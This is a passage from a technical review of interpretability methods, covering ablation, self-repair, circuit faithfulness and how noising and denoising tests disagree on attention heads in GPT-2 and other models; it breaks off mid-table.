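In that last case, opposition that was there all along goes away, and nothing takes over from the missing head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair generally works this way. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on a true-or-false verdict. The paper varied the signal in these neurons in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. Of these, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup component that switches on only when needed should stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the range. On the two-names task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also changed roughly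 in a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

This is good evidence against an emergency switch in the components tested. However, those components came from one task with a one-word answer, and the paper selected them because they write words related to truth or falsity. The paper also found that the divisor explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two papers studied different components on different text.

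This sort of opposition is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write in seven families of open models. In five, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the correction grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain the backup heads in the two-names task.

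Whatever causes self-repair, the ablation result correctly shows what the model would output without the head if everything else could respond. It is a false negative only when someone takes it to be the head's own contribution. To measure that contribution, called the direct effect, a researcher has to freeze the later components at their normal outputs.

It is less clear how often this repair hides an important component. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise point out that if repair restores 70% of the effect, the remaining 30% is usually visible. But both arguments assume that repair is partial, and on the two-names task it was nearly complete.

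### Ablating groups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured what the backup heads do in the two-names task. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the name movers were removed and the backups were held at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had made up for part of the loss.

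Wang and colleagues had already identified these backups. To find unknown ones, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of primary heads:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated, with } S \text{ already removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated in the intact model})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change that ablating $u$ makes to the model's output. A head that is irrelevant in both conditions scores near zero, and so does one that matters equally in both. A dormant backup scores high. Testing every candidate this way takes two runs per head on each prompt, plus two shared reference runs.

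In the two-names task, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, with similar damage at a similar depth, lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. The scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

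Removing head 9.9 alone tests whether the model needs that head when every other head is available, while removing it along with its backups tests whether the model needs at least one of them. If removing the whole group has a large effect, some members may still not matter, and the model may need the group even when removing any one member has little effect.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two heads in Pythia-14M as the model learned during training to use context to interpret ambiguous words. At an early checkpoint, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. At either stage, the joint ablation alone would suggest that both heads mattered, even though one head accounted for almost all of the later effect.

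Compensation also has limits. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) studied heads that fetch information from earlier in a text. As the experimenters disabled more of the heads in use at each step, others began to act as retrieval heads, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 were disabled.

### Why an unneeded component can look necessary

A damaged model may fail at the target task because the damage impairs its output in general. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of the weights in five models of about a billion parameters and scored the output for 21 symptoms, adapted from clinical tests for the language loss that can follow brain damage. More than half of the responses showed at least one symptom, such as getting stuck in a loop, drifting off topic or becoming unintelligible. A model stuck in a loop will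 also fail an arithmetic test, but that failure doesn't show that the missing part is an arithmetic component. Roll and colleagues treat the symptoms as the outcome of a stress test, not as a description of what the part normally does.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating part of a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but ablating several layers at once did. A researcher who checks for general damage after removing one component therefore needs to check again after removing a group.

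Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits that pass a necessity test are specific to their task. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the two-names task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with a fast approximation to activation patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

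The specificity gap for task $A$ compares its own circuit with those of the other five tasks:

$$\mathrm{gap}_A = \mathrm{drop}_A(\text{circuit of } A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \mathrm{drop}_A(\text{circuit of } B)$$

where $\mathrm{drop}_A$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts $A$ as much as removing its own. They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and whole MLP layers, with two scoring methods (EAP-IG and RelP), and with means in place of zeros.

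| Units and scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Gap with zeros | Gap with means | Correlation between drops with zeros and with means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 | 0.86 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 | 0.80 |

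Circuits built from heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, and for most tasks, removing them hurt performance more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. They were therefore necessary by the usual standard, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing neuron circuits did much more damage to their own task than to others, but these circuits had few neurons in common across examples.

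The make-up of the larger circuits explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and the average example's circuit found with EAP-IG contained between 20 and 24 of them on every task. Hardly any behaviour would survive the removal of that many layers. The result is a serious warning about automatically extracted circuits of this size, but it is less informative about a small set of attention heads traced by hand. Overlap between tasks also need not be a flaw in the method, since a model may really use the same parts for many purposes. Li and Subramani found one clear exception among the larger circuits. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

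The high correlations between results with zeros and results with means show that Li and Subramani's conclusions do not depend on which of the two they used. This is compatible with the large differences that Li and Janson found, because two methods can rank a set of ablations in the same order while disagreeing about the size of every effect. Li and Subramani also removed large sets of components and counted right answers, a coarse measure that does not distinguish many kinds of damage. For a claim about a single head, especially one that gives a percentage, a researcher should still run a second kind of replacement.

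### Wording the result

If ablating head 9.9 has a clear effect, a researcher could write the following (the numbers are invented): "Replacing head 9.9's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names lowered the mean logit difference on the two-names task by 12%, and lowered the corresponding score on a copying task by 1%." The researcher could shorten this to "head 9.9 is necessary to maintain full performance on these prompts" if the text nearby says what replaced the head's output. If the copying score had also fallen by 12%, writing only that the head is necessary for the two-names task would suggest that the effect was specific to that task, so the researcher should say that the head is necessary for both. If there was an effect only when several components were ablated together, the researcher should say that the group is necessary and name it.

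A researcher who gets a null result can write, "With the rest of the network free to respond, replacing head 9.9's output with its average changed the mean logit difference by less than 1%." This result doesn't show that head 9.9 plays no part in the task. If the head's direct effect is large, the researcher can add that it contributes to the answer but that other components make up for its loss. If ablating the head together with its suspected backups also changes nothing, the researcher can report that too and name the backups tested, since there may be others.

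A null result for a whole task also doesn't rule out that some components are necessary for individual prompts. On the two-names task in Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each example's own highest-scoring features, a larger set, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

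## Testing whether a component or circuit is sufficient

Researchers test sufficiency in two ways. In a restoration test (denoising), they measure how much of the behaviour returns when they restore a component. In an isolation test, they ablate everything outside a proposed circuit in a clean run and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The rest of the model can contribute to the behaviour in a restoration test, but in an isolation test it supplies only uninformative values.

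Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, place both tests in a scheme of four, which a researcher can run on the same circuit:

| Base run | What the researcher does | Result if the circuit is right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablates the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency, by restoration |
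| Clean | Ablates everything else | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency, by isolation |
| Corrupted | Restores everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Whether the rest of the model can do without the circuit |

In restoration, the clean signal can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Isolation blocks these routes only if the researcher ablates individual connections, not just whole components.

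### Why restoration finds only a cross-section

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show what restoration misses. An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 then responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". No other component matters, and the corrupted prompts are random English words.

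| Component | Noising it in the clean run | Denoising it in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The vector for "Nobel" | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| The vector for "Peace" | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| The head in layer 0 | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| The neuron in layer 1 | Breaks the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |

Restoring the head brings "Nobel" to the second position, but the word there is still random, so the neuron doesn't receive both words it needs. This is an AND arrangement, in which neither input is enough alone. Restoring the neuron works because its stored output comes from the clean run, where it received both words. A clean activation from any layer carries the effects of all the clean components before it. In the extreme case, replacing the entire residual stream at the last position, just before the model computes its logits, will restore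 any one-token answer but reveal nothing about how the model arrived at it.

The same thing happens with connections. Restoring two of them, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back "Prize", because the head computes the right output once it receives the right word. But a researcher who corrupts every connection outside the circuit has to leave three clean, including the one from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that restoration finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places through which all the relevant information passes, whereas corrupting everything else requires leaving the full circuit clean. A component that fails to restore the behaviour may still be an essential part of the circuit.

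Successful restoration also needs a control, because a patch can change an answer partly by disrupting the one the model would have given. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a question that asked only for the intermediate answer. The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. However, copying the same chosen neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed a median of 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, depending on the model, so part of the effect was disruption that did not depend on "Simba".

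### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Isolation tests usually measure faithfulness, one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues introduced for their circuit in the two-names task. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which was 0.46 for their circuit. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit's was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

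A later version of the score subtracts what remains when the researcher ablates the whole model, written $F(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

If ablating everything left a logit difference of 1 (an invented figure), the same circuit would score 2.10/2.56, or 82%. This floor can depend heavily on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the entire model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer.

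A high faithfulness score is not enough by itself to validate a circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of about half the size, without the backup and negative name movers, and it scored better than the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1 compared with 0.46. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that leaving out components that push against the right answer can compensate for leaving out helpful ones. They call this an unsolved problem.

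Completeness is a stricter requirement. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism. To be complete, the circuit must also stay close to the model when the researcher removes the same components from both, so that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, this difference is small:

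$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, let $K$ be the whole circuit that the researcher found. Removing $K$ from the circuit leaves it empty, while removing $K$ from the model leaves a model that still answers correctly, so the difference is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and subsets built one component at a time to maximize the difference between the circuit and the full model. The first two kinds gave small differences, but the third gave differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. They acknowledge that their circuit fails this hardest version of the test.

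The third criterion, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no irrelevant parts. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing $K$ first allows the test to detect backup heads. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This standard is lenient because the researcher may pick whichever $K$ gives the largest effect. A circuit that is minimal in this sense also may not be the smallest one that works.

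### The same circuit can score below 0% or above 100%

Miller and colleagues took the circuit that had scored 87% and varied the details of the test. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name, and others gave scores above 100%.

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. With the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median was well over 100%, although this test matches their hypothesis most closely.
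- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing those the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger set of reference sentences raised the score.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The real percentages varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so a circuit can have a good average while matching the full model on few individual prompts.

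Testing a circuit's connections rather than its whole components can raise or lower its score, depending on the circuit and the measure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested automatically extracted circuits on a copying task. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When the claim is about particular connections, a test that keeps them all wrongly attributes the effects of the unselected connections to the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which the researcher specified it.

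Other choices have no right answer because they change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". The automatic search of Conmy and colleagues had worked well on it only with zeros. One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each token. Zeros erase the positions, so the circuit needs that connection. Activations from another input contain the same positions, so the circuit can do without it. The accepted reference circuit assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that assumed activations from other inputs, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly. Similarly, a researcher who wants a two-names circuit to include the components that predict that a name comes next should use zeros, and one who takes that prediction as given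 should use averages.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, standardizes these choices. It pairs each prompt with set partner prompts that supply the replacement activations. It computes faithfulness using the formula that subtracts a floor, and does so at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that researchers don't report only the size with the best score.

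The benchmark also separates two aims that researchers had often mixed. The first score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards finding components that help with the task. The second is the area between that curve and the line where faithfulness is 1. It penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Raising a circuit's faithfulness from 1 to 1.2 improves the first score but worsens the second.

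On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a second score of 0.75. A fast approximation to patching did better when it found circuits using activations from the partner prompts (0.03) than when it used averages (0.28). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also tests circuits with partner prompts. Such a benchmark makes methods comparable, but it ranks them only under its own definition of the task.

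### An isolation test in a protein model

*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports an unusually thorough isolation test on ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. With the first amino acid hidden, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 sequences, many of them shuffled or random.

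To find a circuit, they repeatedly removed the component that mattered least until the prediction failed. At first they set components to zero only at the hidden position. Two heads stood out, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6. Together, the two heads produced methionine in every sequence, compared with 50% for the layer-1 head alone and 5% for the layer-6 head alone. But the full model was still processing all the other positions, including a start-of-sequence marker that the layer-6 head reads from.

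They then set everything outside the proposed circuit to zero at every position, which changed the result:

| What remained active | How often the model predicted methionine at the first position |
|---|---|
| Attention in layers 1 and 6 | 0% |
| Attention in layers 1 and 6 at the hidden position, plus three early MLP layers at the start marker | 80.4% |
| The minimal circuit, most often attention in layer 6 and the MLP layers in layers 1, 2 and 4 | 100% |

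The MLP layers build the representations that the layer-6 head needs, both at the start marker and at the hidden position. A restoration test on the same model had not revealed this. Jedryszek and Crook hid an amino acid in the middle of a sequence and copied in the layer-6 attention output from a run with the first amino acid hidden, which fully restored the prediction of methionine. As in the Nobel example, the copied activation already contained the results of the earlier layers' computation.

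The circuit that scored 100% also predicted methionine at 41% of the positions inside proteins, where the full model never predicted it. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that the circuit's signal is present everywhere and that other circuits normally override it. They have not yet identified those circuits, and the 41% could partly reflect unfamiliar internal states caused by setting most of the network to zero. In either case, the circuit is sufficient for predicting methionine at the start of a protein but not for predicting it only there, a difference that a test confined to first positions would have missed.

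### Scoring removal and recovery on the same heads

A researcher can also choose components by necessity and restoration together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this for attention heads in Pythia-410M. The prompts contain 200 symbols, some B and some C, and ask the model to choose between two words, such as "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct. The effect of interest, $\Delta$, is the change in the logit difference between prompts with 50 Bs and prompts with 150. Each set of heads gets two scores:

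$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ is the effect left after setting the heads' outputs to zero. $\Gamma$ is the change from replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with the other count. The recovery score averages over both directions. Suppose $\Delta$ is 2. If ablation leaves an effect of 0.5, removal is 0.75. If the replacement produces a change of 2.4, recovery is 0.8, because overshooting lowers the score.

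The method adds one head at a time, up to 12, to maximise the average of the two scores. The comparison below is with sets of the same size chosen only by sensitivity, which is how much each head's direct contribution to the answer changes with the counts.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Joint method: removal, recovery | Sensitivity alone: removal, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906, 0.974 | 0.920, 0.960 |
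| Cs first | 12 | 0.655, 0.759 | 0.704, 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916, 0.914 | 0.934, 0.831 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866, 0.823 | 0.895, 0.716 |

With the Bs first, the two methods tied overall. In the other three orders, the joint method gained 0.083 to 0.111 in recovery and lost 0.018 to 0.049 in removal. The heads whose loss does the most damage therefore differ slightly from those that best transfer the effect, so optimising one score means losing some of the other. The trade-off is small here, but the comparison covers only one model, and three of the four orders reuse identical prompts, so they can't be used to estimate how much the results vary.

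### Other circuits, and the unaltered model

Very different circuits can pass a sufficiency test for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the two-names task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both favoured the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate.

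Chen and colleagues' isolation results do not establish their conclusion that several such circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Removing the first circuit left more than 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing. The second circuit evidently does not work as an independent backup in that setting. Overlap also depends on how strict the search criterion is. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to get the names right, and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output.

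Different lists of connections may also describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits differed, even when the search was repeated with words of similar frequency. But in all except the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and activations were interchangeable between the groups. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. A second sufficient circuit therefore disproves the claim that the first is the only one, but does not by itself show that the model has a second mechanism.

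Restoration has the same limitation. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, at least two non-overlapping subsets could each do so. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer.

Sufficiency also doesn't show that the unaltered model relies on the circuit. In GPT-2 small, a circuit consisting of everything except the three name movers is 95% faithful because the backup heads compensate, even though the name movers are the main heads writing the right name in the unaltered model.

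The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In isolation, it favoured the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the right name's score. This is probably because the isolated head receives the content it copies but not the signals that direct its attention. If it attends equally to every word, it will lower the score of the repeated name more than that of the name that occurs once, so the right name will score higher. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. The full model does depend on these connections as a group, but it probably uses them differently from the isolated circuit.

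## When removing and replacing a component give different answers

Necessity tests and restoration tests on the same component often give different results, and both can be correct. One test may alter a clean run and the other a corrupted run, or the two may insert different values, such as zeros and an activation from another prompt. Either difference alone can change the result.

### AND and OR arrangements

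The Nobel circuit is an AND arrangement, which needs both inputs, whereas an OR arrangement needs only one. Heimersheim and Nanda use these arrangements to explain why noising and denoising find different components. Suppose components A and B both feed component C, the only one of the three connected directly to the output. The behaviour scores 1 when C receives the inputs it needs and 0 otherwise. The table adds a third arrangement, a sum, in which A and B each contribute half of the score.

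| Arrangement | Clean run | Clean run, A noised | Corrupted run, A denoised | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the AND arrangement, as in the Nobel example, noising finds both inputs and denoising finds neither. In the OR arrangement, denoising either input restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both, while noising A achieves nothing because B still carries the clean signal. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on OR arrangements has "denoising" in two places where the sense requires "noising".)

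*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects automatic circuit searches, most of which use noising. Some searches noise connections one at a time and leave each one noised if the behaviour survives. They discard whichever input of an OR they reach first and keep the other, which has now become essential, so the resulting circuit depends on the search order. Faster methods that estimate each connection's effect while all the others are clean miss both inputs.

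The smallest circuit that can perform the task on its own therefore contains every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest set of connections whose removal destroys the behaviour instead contains only one input of each AND gate and every input of each OR gate.

To sort the connections, Chen and colleagues run the search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They assign a connection to an AND if only noising finds it, to an OR if only denoising finds it, and to a sum if both do. The two searches must be equally strict. If the noising search is less strict, it will keep some connections in sums that the denoising search drops, and these will be wrongly assigned to ANDs. In the language-model circuits they sorted this way, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often joined routes with different functions.

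### Measuring the interaction

Components in real networks respond by degrees, so few of them fit one of these arrangements exactly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes the disagreement with a number instead, which a researcher can compute from four runs. Let $Y$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, with subscripts for the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run with the component noised and the corrupted run with it denoised. Then:

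$$\text{PIE} = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corr}}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corr}}$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is the component's effect when everything around it is corrupted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is the PIE plus the interaction effect (INT), the part that depends on the state of the rest of the network. For the arrangements in the table above, INT is 1 for the AND, −1 for the OR and 0 for the sum. A positive INT means that the component contributes more when the rest of the network is clean, and a negative INT means that it contributes less. These names come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, but their usage varies. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for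 what is called PIE here, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on its terms.

The interaction arises because a patch changes only part of what later layers read. The rest reaches them through the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer, which together form the component's bypass. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the difference in its bypass. Then

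$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero, however different the prompts are, if the later layers simply add the two effects together, as linear layers would.

Simple addition is common in the small transformers that researchers compile from known programs to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, the size of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these networks without handling interactions.

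In trained language models, how much noising and denoising disagree depends largely on the corrupted prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each method. On subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996. On the two-names task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the names and 0.509 when they contained unrelated names. For corrupted prompts that differed more from the originals, the correlation was lower in larger models. It fell to 0.15 for unrelated names in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10 on Greater-Than, a task that asks for a plausible end date after a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

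### Noising and denoising the two-names heads

The results for individual heads show how misleading either test can be alone. They are measured in logit difference and averaged over 1,000 two-names prompts in GPT-2 small, each paired with a corrupted prompt in which every name is new and none repeats.

| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
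| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 ranks as the most important of the 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising, because the interaction then cancels most of its effect. Noising head 9.6, one of the three name movers, raises the logit difference by 0.473, so a researcher who ran only that test would classify the head as harmful.

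Heads 5.5 and 8.6 show the opposite pattern. Noising either one lowers performance by more than one logit, but denoising either one restores almost none. This is probably because these heads help the name movers avoid "John" and copy "Mary", and a corrupted prompt about three other people contains neither name.

Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Four of the heads labelled as backups rank between 4 and 12 by denoising, but between 15 and 128 by noising. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, by noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, does by denoising.

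A milder corruption would only hide the problem. When the corrupted prompts only swap the names, the two rankings nearly match, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 in the noising ranking. These heads contribute almost entirely through the interaction, so a prompt that reveals them also makes the two tests disagree.

The effects also varied a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average size.

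### Interactions between components

A negative INT can come from a backup, as in an OR arrangement, but a later head that opposes the signal could produce the same sign. For instance, if head 10.7 writes against a name only when that name is in the prompt, it will offset a name mover's contribution in the clean run but not in the corrupted one. INT does not identify which other component is responsible, because it compares a component with its whole bypass.

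To look for a backup, a researcher can noise two components separately and then together:

$$\text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{loss}(A) + \text{loss}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

Here each loss is the drop in the logit difference, and xINT is the cross-interaction. Its signs are opposite to those of INT. Noising one input of an OR produces a loss of 0 and noising both produces a loss of 1, so xINT is 1. For an AND, the loss is 1 whether one input is noised or both, so xINT is −1.

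Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 behave like name movers and have a negative INT. If they compensated for the name movers, noising them should reduce task performance more once all three name movers are gone. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the performance drop changed by at most 0.02. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, yet the drop from noising it rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 has an INT near zero, but it switched from hurting task performance to helping it.

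Gong and colleagues had more success finding the eight labelled backups as a group, but they set the heads' outputs to zero and measured the change in the model's whole output distribution. A head may therefore count as a backup by one test and not by the other. They also prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. A score built only from those quantities can't distinguish the two, so their method removes the primary components first.

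A positive cross-interaction does not prove backup either. Without head 8.6, the negative name mover 10.7 does half as much harm (0.62 instead of 1.25). This makes the cross-interaction positive, even though head 10.7 depends on head 8.6 and does not replace it.

The pair test can still reveal undocumented overlaps. An earlier study of the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small had described the model's early MLP layers mostly as a chain, in which each layer relies on those before it. Ablating MLP layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so the functions of the two layers partly overlap.

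Interactions between large groups of components can be so strong that removing more of the network does less damage. Noising the 26 heads of the two-names circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger removal did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. This happens because the other 118 heads push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name once the circuit has been noised. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. Anyone making a claim about what these heads contribute therefore needs to specify whether the circuit was intact.

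### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can also disagree when there is no interaction at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses an idealised network in which the components' contributions simply add up. The sign of a score decides between two answers:

$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i \, \alpha_i(x)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the level of component $i$ on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is a fixed weight, and $c(x)$ is everything else. Patching component $i$ from a source prompt into a base prompt replaces $\alpha_i(\text{base})$ with $\alpha_i(\text{source})$, and ablation replaces it with zero. All the other terms stay the same, so the score changes by

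$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(\text{source}) - \alpha_i(\text{base})], \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(\text{base})$$

Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while ablation changes it by the component's contribution on one of them. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is small.

Suppose three components each have a weight of 1, a level of −½ on the base prompt and a level of 1 on the source prompt. The base score is −1, and the answer flips if the score becomes positive.

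| Intervention on the base run | Calculation | New score | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one component | −1 + (1 + ½) | +0.5 | Yes |
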